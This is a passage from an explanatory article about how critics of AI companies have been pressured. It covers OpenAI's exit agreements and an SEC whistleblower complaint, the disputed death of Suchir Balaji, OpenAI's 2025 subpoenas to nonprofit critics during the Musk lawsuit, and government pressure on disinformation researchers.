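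In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible violations of securities law. In larger cases, the SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of making staff give up such rewards and seek the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

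The 2024 release expressly allowed a former employee to give information to any federal agency and did not require her to ask OpenAI first. It also made her waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on her behalf. A later clause described the waiver as covering recovery "from OpenAI". The SEC pays whistleblower rewards from a government fund, so OpenAI could argue that the waiver did not affect those rewards. But an employee with seven days to decide and no lawyer might well have concluded that she could never collect a reward.

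The wording of this one release can't settle the complaint, which also concerned employment and nondisclosure agreements. No outcome is publicly known. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence for either side.

### Similar terms at other companies

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong that the company, like OpenAI, had asked some departing staff for non-disparagement promises, which it put in their severance agreements. He wrote that Anthropic would not enforce these clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Anthropic's practice differed from OpenAI's in that severance is extra money an employee can turn down, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic threatened vested equity. As at OpenAI, though, the secrecy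 around the clauses meant that outsiders could not tell who had agreed to stay silent.

In October 2024 Anthropic added two promises about non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It promised not to use such clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to stop people from revealing that a clause existed. OpenAI's comparable commitment is its May 2024 decision to drop the clauses from its standard exit papers. Both commitments are voluntary and the companies could later change them, which is one reason supporters of a federal AI whistleblower bill cite OpenAI's agreements.

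### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's more recent case can look similar to Kokotajlo's but involves a different kind of loss. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. His post on X drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He called for more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving AI models might be necessary.

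Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. He had worked there for four months, and by his account employees had to stay for six before their stock began to vest. Anyone who left after four months would have lost the same shares, whatever their reason for leaving. OpenAI's 2023 terms were stricter, since nothing vested there for a year.

Leaving when he did was expensive for Coxon, and he said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it less likely that he was exaggerating for money, but it does not show that Anthropic punished him or tried to buy his silence. He also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

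Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, openly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and still owned equity in it when he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". If he had left OpenAI in early 2024 and signed its release, that statement could have given the company grounds to try to take the equity back.

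## The death of Suchir Balaji and the dispute over it

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly accused the company in October 2024 of breaking copyright law. On November 26 police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment. He was 26. The city's medical examiner concluded that he had died by suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents believe that someone killed him for criticizing OpenAI. No public evidence links the company to his death.

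OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened its critics with financial loss. Some people now cite Balaji's death as a sign that critics of AI companies are in physical danger too, but the record gives little support for that.

### His criticism of OpenAI

Balaji joined OpenAI after graduating from the University of California, Berkeley, and helped gather the data used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024.

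On October 23 the New York Times published an interview with Balaji, who also set out his argument in an essay on his website. US law lets people copy copyrighted work without permission if it is "fair use", which courts judge on four factors, including harm to the market for the original. Balaji argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT fail this test because they learn from people's writing and then produce text that can replace it. OpenAI said that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use covered the practice.

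Some lawyers found the essay weak. *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025) quotes Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property attorney, as saying that it read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer". Another lawyer said Balaji misunderstood the law in fundamental ways.

Balaji also told the Times that he expected OpenAI to do society more harm than good, and his mother later said he saw unregulated AI as a danger to humanity. But his public argument was about copyright, not catastrophic risk. Some people object to calling him a whistleblower because he revealed no inside information.

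The New York Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. On November 18 its lawyers named Balaji in a court filing among the people who might have relevant documents, several of whom were current or former OpenAI employees. He was prepared to testify, according to Garfinkle and Schwartz. Some later coverage probably overstates his role by calling him a "key" witness. Hulbert thought the newspaper would have used Balaji's testimony "for color" in front of a jury, and the lawsuit continued after his death.

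### What the city found

The police and the medical examiner released a joint letter and a 13-page report on February 14, 2025. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide*, quote the examiner's conclusion that there was "no evidence or information" to establish any other cause and manner of death. The police said, more narrowly, that they had insufficient evidence of a homicide.

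The evidence that Balaji was alone is the most important part of the official case. The only door to his fourth-floor apartment was deadbolted from the inside, and the windows opened about four inches, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Autopsy* (2025). Investigators found no forced entry and no disturbance. They also found no indication in video or key-fob records that anyone else had gone in, which matters because a locked door might not rule out someone with a key.

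The weapon belonged to Balaji. The city says he bought it in January 2023, while Garfinkle and Schwartz say January 2024. Either date is months before he left OpenAI or criticized the company in public. A friend said that others in their group owned similar weapons for recreation and self-defense, and that the purchase had not seemed unusual. Investigators found Balaji's DNA on the weapon, as expected since he owned it, and traces on his hands consistent with his having used it. They also considered toxicology results and recent searches on his computer.

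Accounts of his state of mind are mixed. His mother, Poornima Ramarao, told investigators that he had been under significant stress and was looking for a new job. His father, Balaji Ramamurthy, told The San Francisco Standard that his son had felt "fear and anxiousness" after going public. But friends who went backpacking with him a few days before his death noticed nothing wrong and were planning another trip with him. One friend said that "you can never really tell with these sorts of things". Neither his stress nor his plans establish whether he died by suicide.

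### The parents' private examinations

In December 2024 Ramarao hired Joseph Cohen, a forensic pathologist, to carry out a second autopsy. According to a complaint the parents later filed in court, Cohen considered the path of the fatal injury "atypical and uncommon" for a suicide. He also noted a bruise on Balaji's head. The city's examiner reported a single wound and no bruises.

Cohen's first observation is weak evidence of murder because an uncommon injury is still possible without one. The bruise deserves more attention because the two examinations seem to disagree about a physical fact, but a bruise can come from a fall as well as an attack. Outsiders can't weigh Cohen's reasoning because the family had not released his report as of September 2025, and he did not respond to requests for comment from Garfinkle and Schwartz.

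Ramarao has made stronger claims about the autopsy than her lawyers have. She told The San Francisco Standard that it proved her son could not have inflicted the injury himself. Joseph Goethals, then the family's attorney, said he "would not characterize it as conclusively proving murder". Her description of the wound's position also conflicts with the family's complaint, which gives the same position as the city's examiner.

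The parents also consulted Dinesh Rao, formerly the chief forensic pathologist in a unit of Jamaica's Ministry of National Security. Rao never visited the apartment and worked from photographs Ramarao sent him. In a 28-page report, he asked whether police had taken fingerprints and whether Balaji had left a note. He also thought some blood patterns did not fit suicide and that a hair in the apartment was not Balaji's.

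The lack of a note means little, since many people who die by suicide leave none. Blood patterns could matter more, but an examiner can learn less from photographs than from the scene itself, and the city's investigators reached the opposite conclusion after examining the apartment. Futurism describes the hair as synthetic, and Ramarao said in February 2025 that the family had sent it for testing. The parents do not appear to have published a result. Even if the hair were traced to another person, investigators would still have to establish that the person was in the apartment at the time of the death, because the hair could have been left at another time.

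Ramarao has also claimed that someone ransacked the apartment, that there were signs of a struggle and that documents were missing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Tons of inconsistencies’*. The evidence for all three claims is mainly the family's own statements. The official finding of no disturbance contradicts the first two, and the third is harder to check because no public inventory lists the papers Balaji had at home.

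### Complaints about the investigation

The parents have a better case about how officials treated them. In their complaint, they alleged that 40 minutes after her son's body was found, a representative of the medical examiner told Ramarao he had died by suicide. They also said that no officer or examiner had asked her about him, even after she explained that he had spoken out against OpenAI. The later report draws on a statement from her, so someone evidently took one at some point. But if her account of that first conversation is right, the city gave the family a conclusion before it could have investigated very far.

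The city was also inconsistent about whether the investigation was still open. Kevin Rooney, another lawyer for the family and a former prosecutor, told KQED that officials had first said it was closed but released no report, then refused to release one because it was still open. Police told Garfinkle and Schwartz that it had remained open throughout. Rooney accepted that investigators need to keep some details private but said they should at least have kept the family informed.

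A more specific dispute concerns security video. After the official report came out, Ramarao wrote that police had never collected footage from the building's leasing office. The joint letter refers to video evidence, and police had earlier told her lawyers informally that detectives had reviewed the building's recordings. Both accounts could be true if the detectives watched the recordings without taking copies, or got them from someone other than the leasing office. The public record does not show which cameras or days the footage they reviewed came from.

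The parents also claimed police had not examined their son's phone or laptop. The official report mentions searches on a desktop computer, so investigators examined at least one device, but not necessarily the phone or laptop. Two of Balaji's friends said they had no opinion on how he died but wanted a more thorough investigation. One said the police had never called to ask for information.

These complaints are reasons to ask for more records, but they are not evidence that anyone killed Balaji, because poor communication and an incomplete search can occur in any death investigation.

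### The lawsuits

Ramarao and Ramamurthy have filed two lawsuits, neither against OpenAI. The first, filed on January 31, 2025, sought to make San Francisco release its records of the death. The city's letter and report followed two weeks later. Rooney told India Currents that the investigation was "far from complete" and that his team would seek more material, including the officers' body camera footage.

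On September 22, 2025, Balaji's parents sued the owner of his apartment building, Alta Laguna LLC, and the company that had managed it, Holland Partner Group. They seek at least $1 million on nine counts, including wrongful death, negligence, fraud and obstruction of evidence, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Parents of dead OpenAI whistleblower sue son’s landlord* (2025). They also asked the court to order the defendants to preserve all video, maintenance records and package logs.

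The parents allege that the companies fired the building's manager right after he disclosed footage to the parents, and gave them two days of video when they had asked for seven. They also say that packages addressed to their son disappeared from the package room after his death and may have contained evidence. Neither company responded to The San Francisco Standard's request for comment. Proving these allegations would show that the companies mishandled possible evidence, but the parents would still need separate proof that someone killed their son.

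As of October 2026, neither lawsuit appears to have produced a reported ruling on how Balaji died. In May 2026 his parents said that new findings were still emerging, including some from that month, according to *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling* (Wang, 2026). Their immediate aim was to have the official ruling changed from suicide to "undetermined", which would not be a finding of murder but would mean that the evidence could not settle how he died.

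### How the case spread

Speculation grew during the eleven weeks between the discovery of Balaji's body and the release of the official report. On December 29, 2024, Ramarao wrote on X that her son had been murdered and called for an FBI investigation. Her post drew nearly three million views and a reply from Elon Musk, who wrote, "This doesn't seem like a suicide," but offered no evidence. Musk co-founded OpenAI, now runs a competitor and has long feuded with Altman.

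In January 2025 Ramarao appeared on Tucker Carlson's online show for more than an hour. Carlson apparently texted Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, during the interview, and Khanna called for an FBI investigation the same day. Khanna said information from Ramarao had inspired him to speak out. His office would not say whether it knew of any active inquiry, and the FBI would neither confirm nor deny one. An anonymous person launched a cryptocurrency that was supposedly meant to fund the parents' legal costs.

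Soon after the death, Ramarao told reporters that she wasn't "pointing fingers" at OpenAI, but by January she and her husband were telling The San Francisco Standard that their son had been murdered at the company's behest. OpenAI wrote on X that month that it was heartbroken by Balaji's death and had offered to help the police. In 2026 his parents attended the trial between Musk and OpenAI in Oakland, partly to support Musk and partly to draw attention to their son's case.

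### The effect on other insiders

There is little public evidence of how Balaji's death affected other people inside AI companies. The clearest effect is on people who knew him or commented on his work. Most of the acquaintances who spoke to Garfinkle and Schwartz asked for anonymity because of the conspiracy theories, as did the lawyer who criticized his essay. They seem to have feared attention from the case, and none of them told the reporters that OpenAI had threatened them.

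Daren Firestone, an attorney who works with whistleblowers, said that speaking out "creates enormous pressure on somebody and a feeling of isolation", which can be hard on even the most robust minds. He advises clients to stay anonymous and use official channels such as government tip lines. Firestone was talking about whistleblowers in general, so his remarks don't explain Balaji's death. In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour.

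Some insiders, including Jacob Coxon and the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, have continued to criticize their employers under their own names. These cases show that fear has not silenced everyone, but not how many others decided to stay quiet.

Balaji's parents have started a foundation in his name, and Ramarao told Wang that whistleblowers and court witnesses need protection. Advocates were already asking Congress for a law to protect AI whistleblowers, and the argument for one does not depend on how Balaji died. *San Fransisco Police Rule OpenAI Whistleblower Death a Suicide in Final Report* (Schweller, 2025) reports the parents' case alongside the advocates' campaign.

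### What would settle the open questions

The most useful step would be for the family to release Cohen's full report and photographs. An independent pathologist could then compare them with the city's and say whether there was a bruise, how old it was and whether the path of the injury was unusual.

A complete log of the building's video and key-fob records would test the finding that Balaji was alone. It would need to run from November 22, when he last spoke to his father, to November 26, when police found him. Two days of footage can't cover that period, and it isn't publicly clear how long he had been dead. Body-camera video could show the state of the apartment when officers entered. The police could also list the devices they examined, and the family could publish the laboratory's results on the hair.

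Some of this material may come out in the landlord case, where the former manager could testify under oath about the footage and his dismissal. The police have said they will reopen the criminal investigation only if there is a basis for a chargeable offense and the time limit has not passed. California sets no time limit for prosecuting murder, so new evidence could still lead to charges years from now.

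## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, 2025

In 2025, while preparing for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticized its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was backing its critics. Several of the nonprofits said the demands went far beyond that question, and some called them intimidation.

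### How the lawsuit reached outsiders

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its founding mission for profit, and tried to block its restructuring. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion to buy the company. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against him on April 9, alleging that he was harassing it to slow it down. A judge let the counterclaims proceed that August, according to Fortune (2025).

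The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look beyond Musk, since proof that he had secretly funded other people's attacks on the company would support its case. OpenAI was also interested in Meta because Musk had approached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about helping to finance the takeover. Fortune (2026) reports that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent.

OpenAI served Meta with a subpoena on June 18, and Meta objected two weeks later. Quartz reports that OpenAI relied on a July 9 order in which the court found evidence about Musk's bid relevant. The first known subpoenas to the nonprofits followed in early August.

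In federal court, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. A recipient who objects in writing, usually within 14 days, doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. Objecting costs much less than asking a judge to cancel the subpoena.

A judge who orders an outsider to comply must protect it from significant expense and can also narrow the demand. The lawyer who issued the subpoena must "take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden", a requirement the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware cited in another case, involving people who had advised Musk at Twitter.

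The advisers in that case argued that the information should come from the parties to the lawsuit. Meta similarly told the court that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and his AI company, xAI. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that Musk's side had said it lacked documents about the bid because its discussions were mostly oral. That is a fair reason to question other people who might have taken part in those discussions.

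### The seven groups

In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) identified seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. Only Encode is known to have filed anything in the lawsuit. It submitted an amicus brief, which is an argument to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode agreed with Musk that blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest.

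| Nonprofit | What it does, or had done about OpenAI | Known part in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Worked on California's SB 53 and opposed the restructuring | Filed an amicus brief |
| The Midas Project | Co-published The OpenAI Files, a critical report, and organized an open letter | Filed no brief |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Joined a public letter against the restructuring | Filed no brief |
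| Ekō | Ran a public campaign against the restructuring | Filed no brief |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets | No reported filing |
| Future of Life Institute | Works to reduce large-scale risks from AI | No reported filing |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Opposed the restructuring | No reported filing |

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, is the source for the claim that three groups filed no brief. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his posts and the main statements from both sides. Page is not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups on a letter opposing the restructuring, but a mistake about who had filed a brief would be easy to catch by checking the court's docket.

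OpenAI also subpoenaed individuals, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode; Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project; and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

### What OpenAI asked for

In early August, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and, separately, Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home while he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published its nine requests.

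Six of the nine concerned Musk, Meta or a bid for OpenAI. They asked, for example, whether Musk had helped to found Encode, had given it money or had been involved in an open letter to OpenAI. Two of the six also covered dealings with the Future of Life Institute. The other three had no such limit:

- **Funders.** OpenAI wanted "Documents sufficient to show all of ENCODE's funding sources", including the name of every donor and the amount and date of each gift.
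- **OpenAI's structure.** It asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning the governance or organizational structure of OpenAI", including possible changes.
- **SB 53.** It asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

The subpoena demanded all communications about SB 53, California's law on AI transparency and whistleblowing, which was still before the legislature. It mentioned Musk's possible involvement in Encode's work on the bill only as one thing the answer should include. Calvin said he would have had to hand over private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena doesn't name those groups, but it would have covered what he had written to them about the bill.

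Johnston is The Midas Project's only employee. A process server came to his home in Oklahoma on August 19, while he was away, and he later received OpenAI's two 15-page subpoenas by email. In them, OpenAI asked for all of the group's funding sources, its documents about OpenAI's governance and anything concerning investment in the company, but did not mention SB 53.

Johnston said that complying would in practice have shown OpenAI everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional offices, allied groups and former OpenAI staff. He was describing what the messages would reveal, not quoting a request for a list of contacts. The OpenAI Files drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and Field points out that the subpoena would have given OpenAI that material. This put those sources at risk, since some may still have owned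 OpenAI equity or owed the company a duty of confidentiality.

OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for its communications about two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have stopped OpenAI's conversion. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said her subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, followed by a request for everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure. She called it "clearly a fishing expedition".

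### OpenAI's explanation and the replies

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe the subpoena in full, in an October post on X that spread widely. Kwon replied that there was "quite a lot more to the story". He said Encode had quickly filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was surprising for a safety group to side with him. Kwon said OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said Encode could simply answer that it had nothing relevant.

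Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, gave a similar reason, saying that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. But some of OpenAI's suspicions had very little evidence behind them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI saw a possible link to Musk because the chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind that company said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

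Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had no part in SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. He accepted that OpenAI could ask Encode about Musk: "If OpenAI had stopped there, maybe you could argue it was in good faith". Page added that the amicus brief included funding information. That may not contradict Kwon, because a statement about who paid for a brief is much narrower than a list of an organization's donors.

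Johnston made a similar concession. He said he would have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI could have looked up his group's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had even less reason to expect the question. Bell said her staff had met OpenAI months earlier and told the company that they had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

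Kwon addressed some of these objections in a second statement. He said several groups that had not filed in the case, including The Midas Project, had campaigned alongside Musk against the restructuring, which raised the same questions about money and coordination. He also said the request for "all" documents about SB 53 was standard language that lawyers for the two sides would later negotiate down. Lawyers often do this, but a group with no legal staff may not know that the request is negotiable, and negotiating costs money.

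The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's position on SB 53. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. Calvin said the company had sent Newsom a letter asking him to exempt developers that did evaluation work with the federal government, which Calvin considered an attempt to gut the bill. If his summary of the letter is right, Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose the bill is generous, although a company can seek a large exemption without asking the governor for a veto.

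The deputy's visit is also in dispute. Kwon said deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that this one had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night.

### Joshua Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, shared Calvin's post and wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though he thought saying so might put his career at risk. He said he was speaking only for himself.

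Achiam thought that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and that OpenAI had good reason to take part in debates about regulation, but he warned against "things that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the subpoenas to the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he called the company's most significant crisis so far. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting people much weaker than itself.

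His post shows that a senior employee who shared OpenAI's distrust of Musk still found the company's conduct hard to defend. He thought he might be risking his career by posting it, which suggests he did not feel entirely safe criticizing OpenAI in public, whether or not the risk was real. He did not claim to know why OpenAI sent the subpoenas, and his post does not establish the reason.

### What the court allowed and what the groups handed over

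Within weeks of OpenAI's demands for evidence about the takeover bid, a judge who had allowed the company to seek it said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering, having seen how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On August 29 a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery about the bid, and any role that Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, would have to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

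Calvin said a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its behavior in discovery. That supports the complaint that the company asked for too much, but the August 29 ruling dealt with Musk's bid, and no ruling on the nonprofits' own subpoenas appears to be public. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on October 2, almost five weeks after that ruling. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre described the demand only as "quite broad", so it isn't clear whether it covered the subject the court had postponed.

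Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and refused to provide its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account is compatible with this. He said Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote. He acknowledged that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

As of October 2025, Johnston had also avoided producing everything OpenAI asked for. What the other groups handed over, if anything, is not publicly known.

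OpenAI completed its restructuring that month. On May 18, 2026, a jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued too late. OpenAI says the court has since affirmed the verdict. The verdict doesn't settle whether the restructuring was proper, and it has no bearing on whether the nonprofits were working for Musk. On a web page about its conflict with Musk, OpenAI still alleges that he ran a smear campaign and coordinated with Zuckerberg, but it doesn't name any of the seven groups there.

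### Coordination or intimidation

OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk was suing the company while trying to buy it, and he had privately approached another competitor for help. Encode had supported him in court. It had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A lawyer trying to prove a hidden campaign would reasonably ask about that money, though it does not show that Musk directed Encode's work.

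Critics noted that the subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53 and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the restructuring. The timing also has an innocent explanation. The subpoenas came about a month after the court ruled that evidence about Musk's bid was relevant, and a company preparing its defense would probably have sent them then, whatever was happening in the legislature.

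The search for Musk's influence doesn't explain the three unlimited requests. They would have covered a retired teacher's $500 donation to Encode, or an email from Calvin to a state senator about protecting whistleblowers, even if neither had anything to do with Musk. OpenAI could have asked only about money from Musk, Meta or other competitors, and about contacts with them over SB 53. Other requests in the same subpoena already asked for much of this.

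Opposition to the restructuring was also poor evidence of a link to Musk. AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote that most of the AI safety community was skeptical of OpenAI's change to a for-profit. Page said that Encode, LASST, Ekō and The Midas Project had all publicly criticized Musk. He also noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief in the case, and joked that she must be about to get a subpoena too.

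Subpoenas to people who were not parties to this lawsuit were fairly common. Musk's lawyers wanted testimony from Mira Murati, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive. They tried 11 times to serve her in person before a judge let them use Federal Express, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*. Unlike Johnston, who had studied OpenAI from outside, Murati had helped to run it and could describe events inside the company.

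Journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering similar cases, he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who habitually use "scorched-earth tactics" and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, another commentator, called that phrase "extremely hyperbolic". Lee's suggestion would explain the requests' broad wording without assuming a plan to frighten critics, but it fits less well with Kwon's later decision to defend the requests rather than call them a lawyer's mistake.

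No public document shows that anyone at OpenAI intended to intimidate the groups, and OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk or Meta controlled any of them. OpenAI apparently let Encode's objection stand, but its reason is unclear. It may never have expected to get the papers, or it may have decided after the August ruling that it would lose. The published requests show that OpenAI sought far more than it needed to find out whether Musk was behind its critics.

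### What the subpoenas cost

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying with the subpoenas would require extensive searches and very detailed answers, and that fighting them would be just as expensive. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin, its general counsel, estimated saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Encode had only three full-time employees, so a dispute that occupied Calvin took up much of its capacity. He called it the most stressful period of his professional life. For The Midas Project, a $20,000 legal bill would have exceeded a quarter of its annual income.

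Johnston also tried to buy legal insurance after receiving the subpoenas. He said that every insurer he approached turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is his own account, and he did not name the insurers, but it is plausible because insurers are wary of taking on customers already involved in a legal dispute. There is no evidence that OpenAI expected insurers to refuse him, but the lack of cover could make Johnston more cautious about what he publishes.

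The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among several reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about OpenAI. The effect on individuals is harder to measure, but an OpenAI employee considering talking to Encode about a safety problem now had reason to worry that the company might demand their messages.

### Would a law against silencing critics have helped?

Many US states have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs. These are weak lawsuits that a company or powerful person brings to punish a critic with legal costs. California's law lets the defendant ask a judge to strike a claim early if it arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success. If the plaintiff can't, the case ends and the plaintiff usually pays the defendant's legal fees.

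If OpenAI had sued The Midas Project in California over its report, Johnston could have tried to use this law. The law would have done little against the subpoena, because OpenAI had made no claim against him for a judge to strike. A company can therefore use a subpoena to impose some of the burdens of a lawsuit on a critic without risking the penalty for filing a meritless one.

The constitutional right to freedom of association offers better protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a demand for a political campaign's internal messages. It held that if disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, the side seeking the messages must tailor its request carefully and show that the messages are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court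 struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state.

thezvi, in what he called an amateur legal analysis, cited both cases against OpenAI's requests. They would have given Encode a good argument for keeping its donor list and internal strategy private. Its emails with legislators and former OpenAI employees are a harder case, since *Perry* protected only a campaign's internal communications. The ruling also does not bind federal judges in Oklahoma, where Johnston would probably have had to make his argument.

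Federal judges can also order a party or its lawyer to pay a subpoenaed outsider's legal fees and lost earnings if the party or lawyer didn't take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on the outsider. But the outsider normally has to ask for the money and show that the subpoena was unreasonable, which takes more legal work. None of the seven groups is known to have asked for it.

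## Pressure from governments: from disinformation research to AI safety

OpenAI could demand its critics' documents only because it was already in a lawsuit. A congressional committee can demand documents whenever the request serves its legislative or oversight work. The executive branch can also cancel a grant, revoke a visa or blacklist a supplier. American researchers of online disinformation faced several of these measures before AI safety became a political target. Some activists and officials now say that AI safety groups are doing the same work under another name.

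### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which opened in 2019, studied how people abuse social media. Before the 2020 US election it joined the University of Washington and two other organizations in the Election Integrity Partnership, whose members looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. According to their final report, platforms removed, labeled or put a warning on about 35% of the links that members sent them.

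Republicans in Congress saw this as a way around the First Amendment, which stops the government from suppressing lawful speech but does not bind private groups. Federal election-security officials had been in contact with the partnership, and critics argued that the government was using researchers to get rid of posts it could not lawfully remove itself. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford's records. America First Legal, founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers on behalf of two people who said the partnership had helped censor them.

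*Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz, CEO, The American Sunlight Project (DIS0054)*, a statement to the UK Parliament, defends the researchers. Jankowicz, who briefly led a US government board on disinformation in 2022, argues that they have a First Amendment right to study public posts and tell platforms or officials what they find. Platforms are private businesses and can enforce their own rules as they choose. She adds that the Trump administration also benefited from such exchanges. Trump was president when the partnership did its election work, which supports her point.

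The critics have better evidence that the government pressured platforms than they have against the researchers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to take down posts about COVID-19. Two months earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether such pressure was unlawful, ruling 6–3 that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the restrictions on their posts. The platforms took no action on most of the links the researchers reported, so the researchers were hardly giving orders. But a private group that gets action on a third of its reports has real influence over what people can read, and critics can fairly ask who gave it that role.

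Answering the inquiries was expensive whether or not the accusations were right. The Washington Post reported in June 2024 that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. By then the Stanford Internet Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had left, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. Platformer reported that the university was winding down the Observatory, which would do no more research on elections.

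Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said work on child safety would continue. It also said the group's founding grants would soon run out, so legal pressure may not have been the only cause. Few employers of AI safety researchers could have paid such a legal bill, and a group as small as The Midas Project could not.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, began canceling grants for work on misinformation. It said it would not support research that could be used to infringe Americans' speech.

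### The visa restrictions and Imran Ahmed

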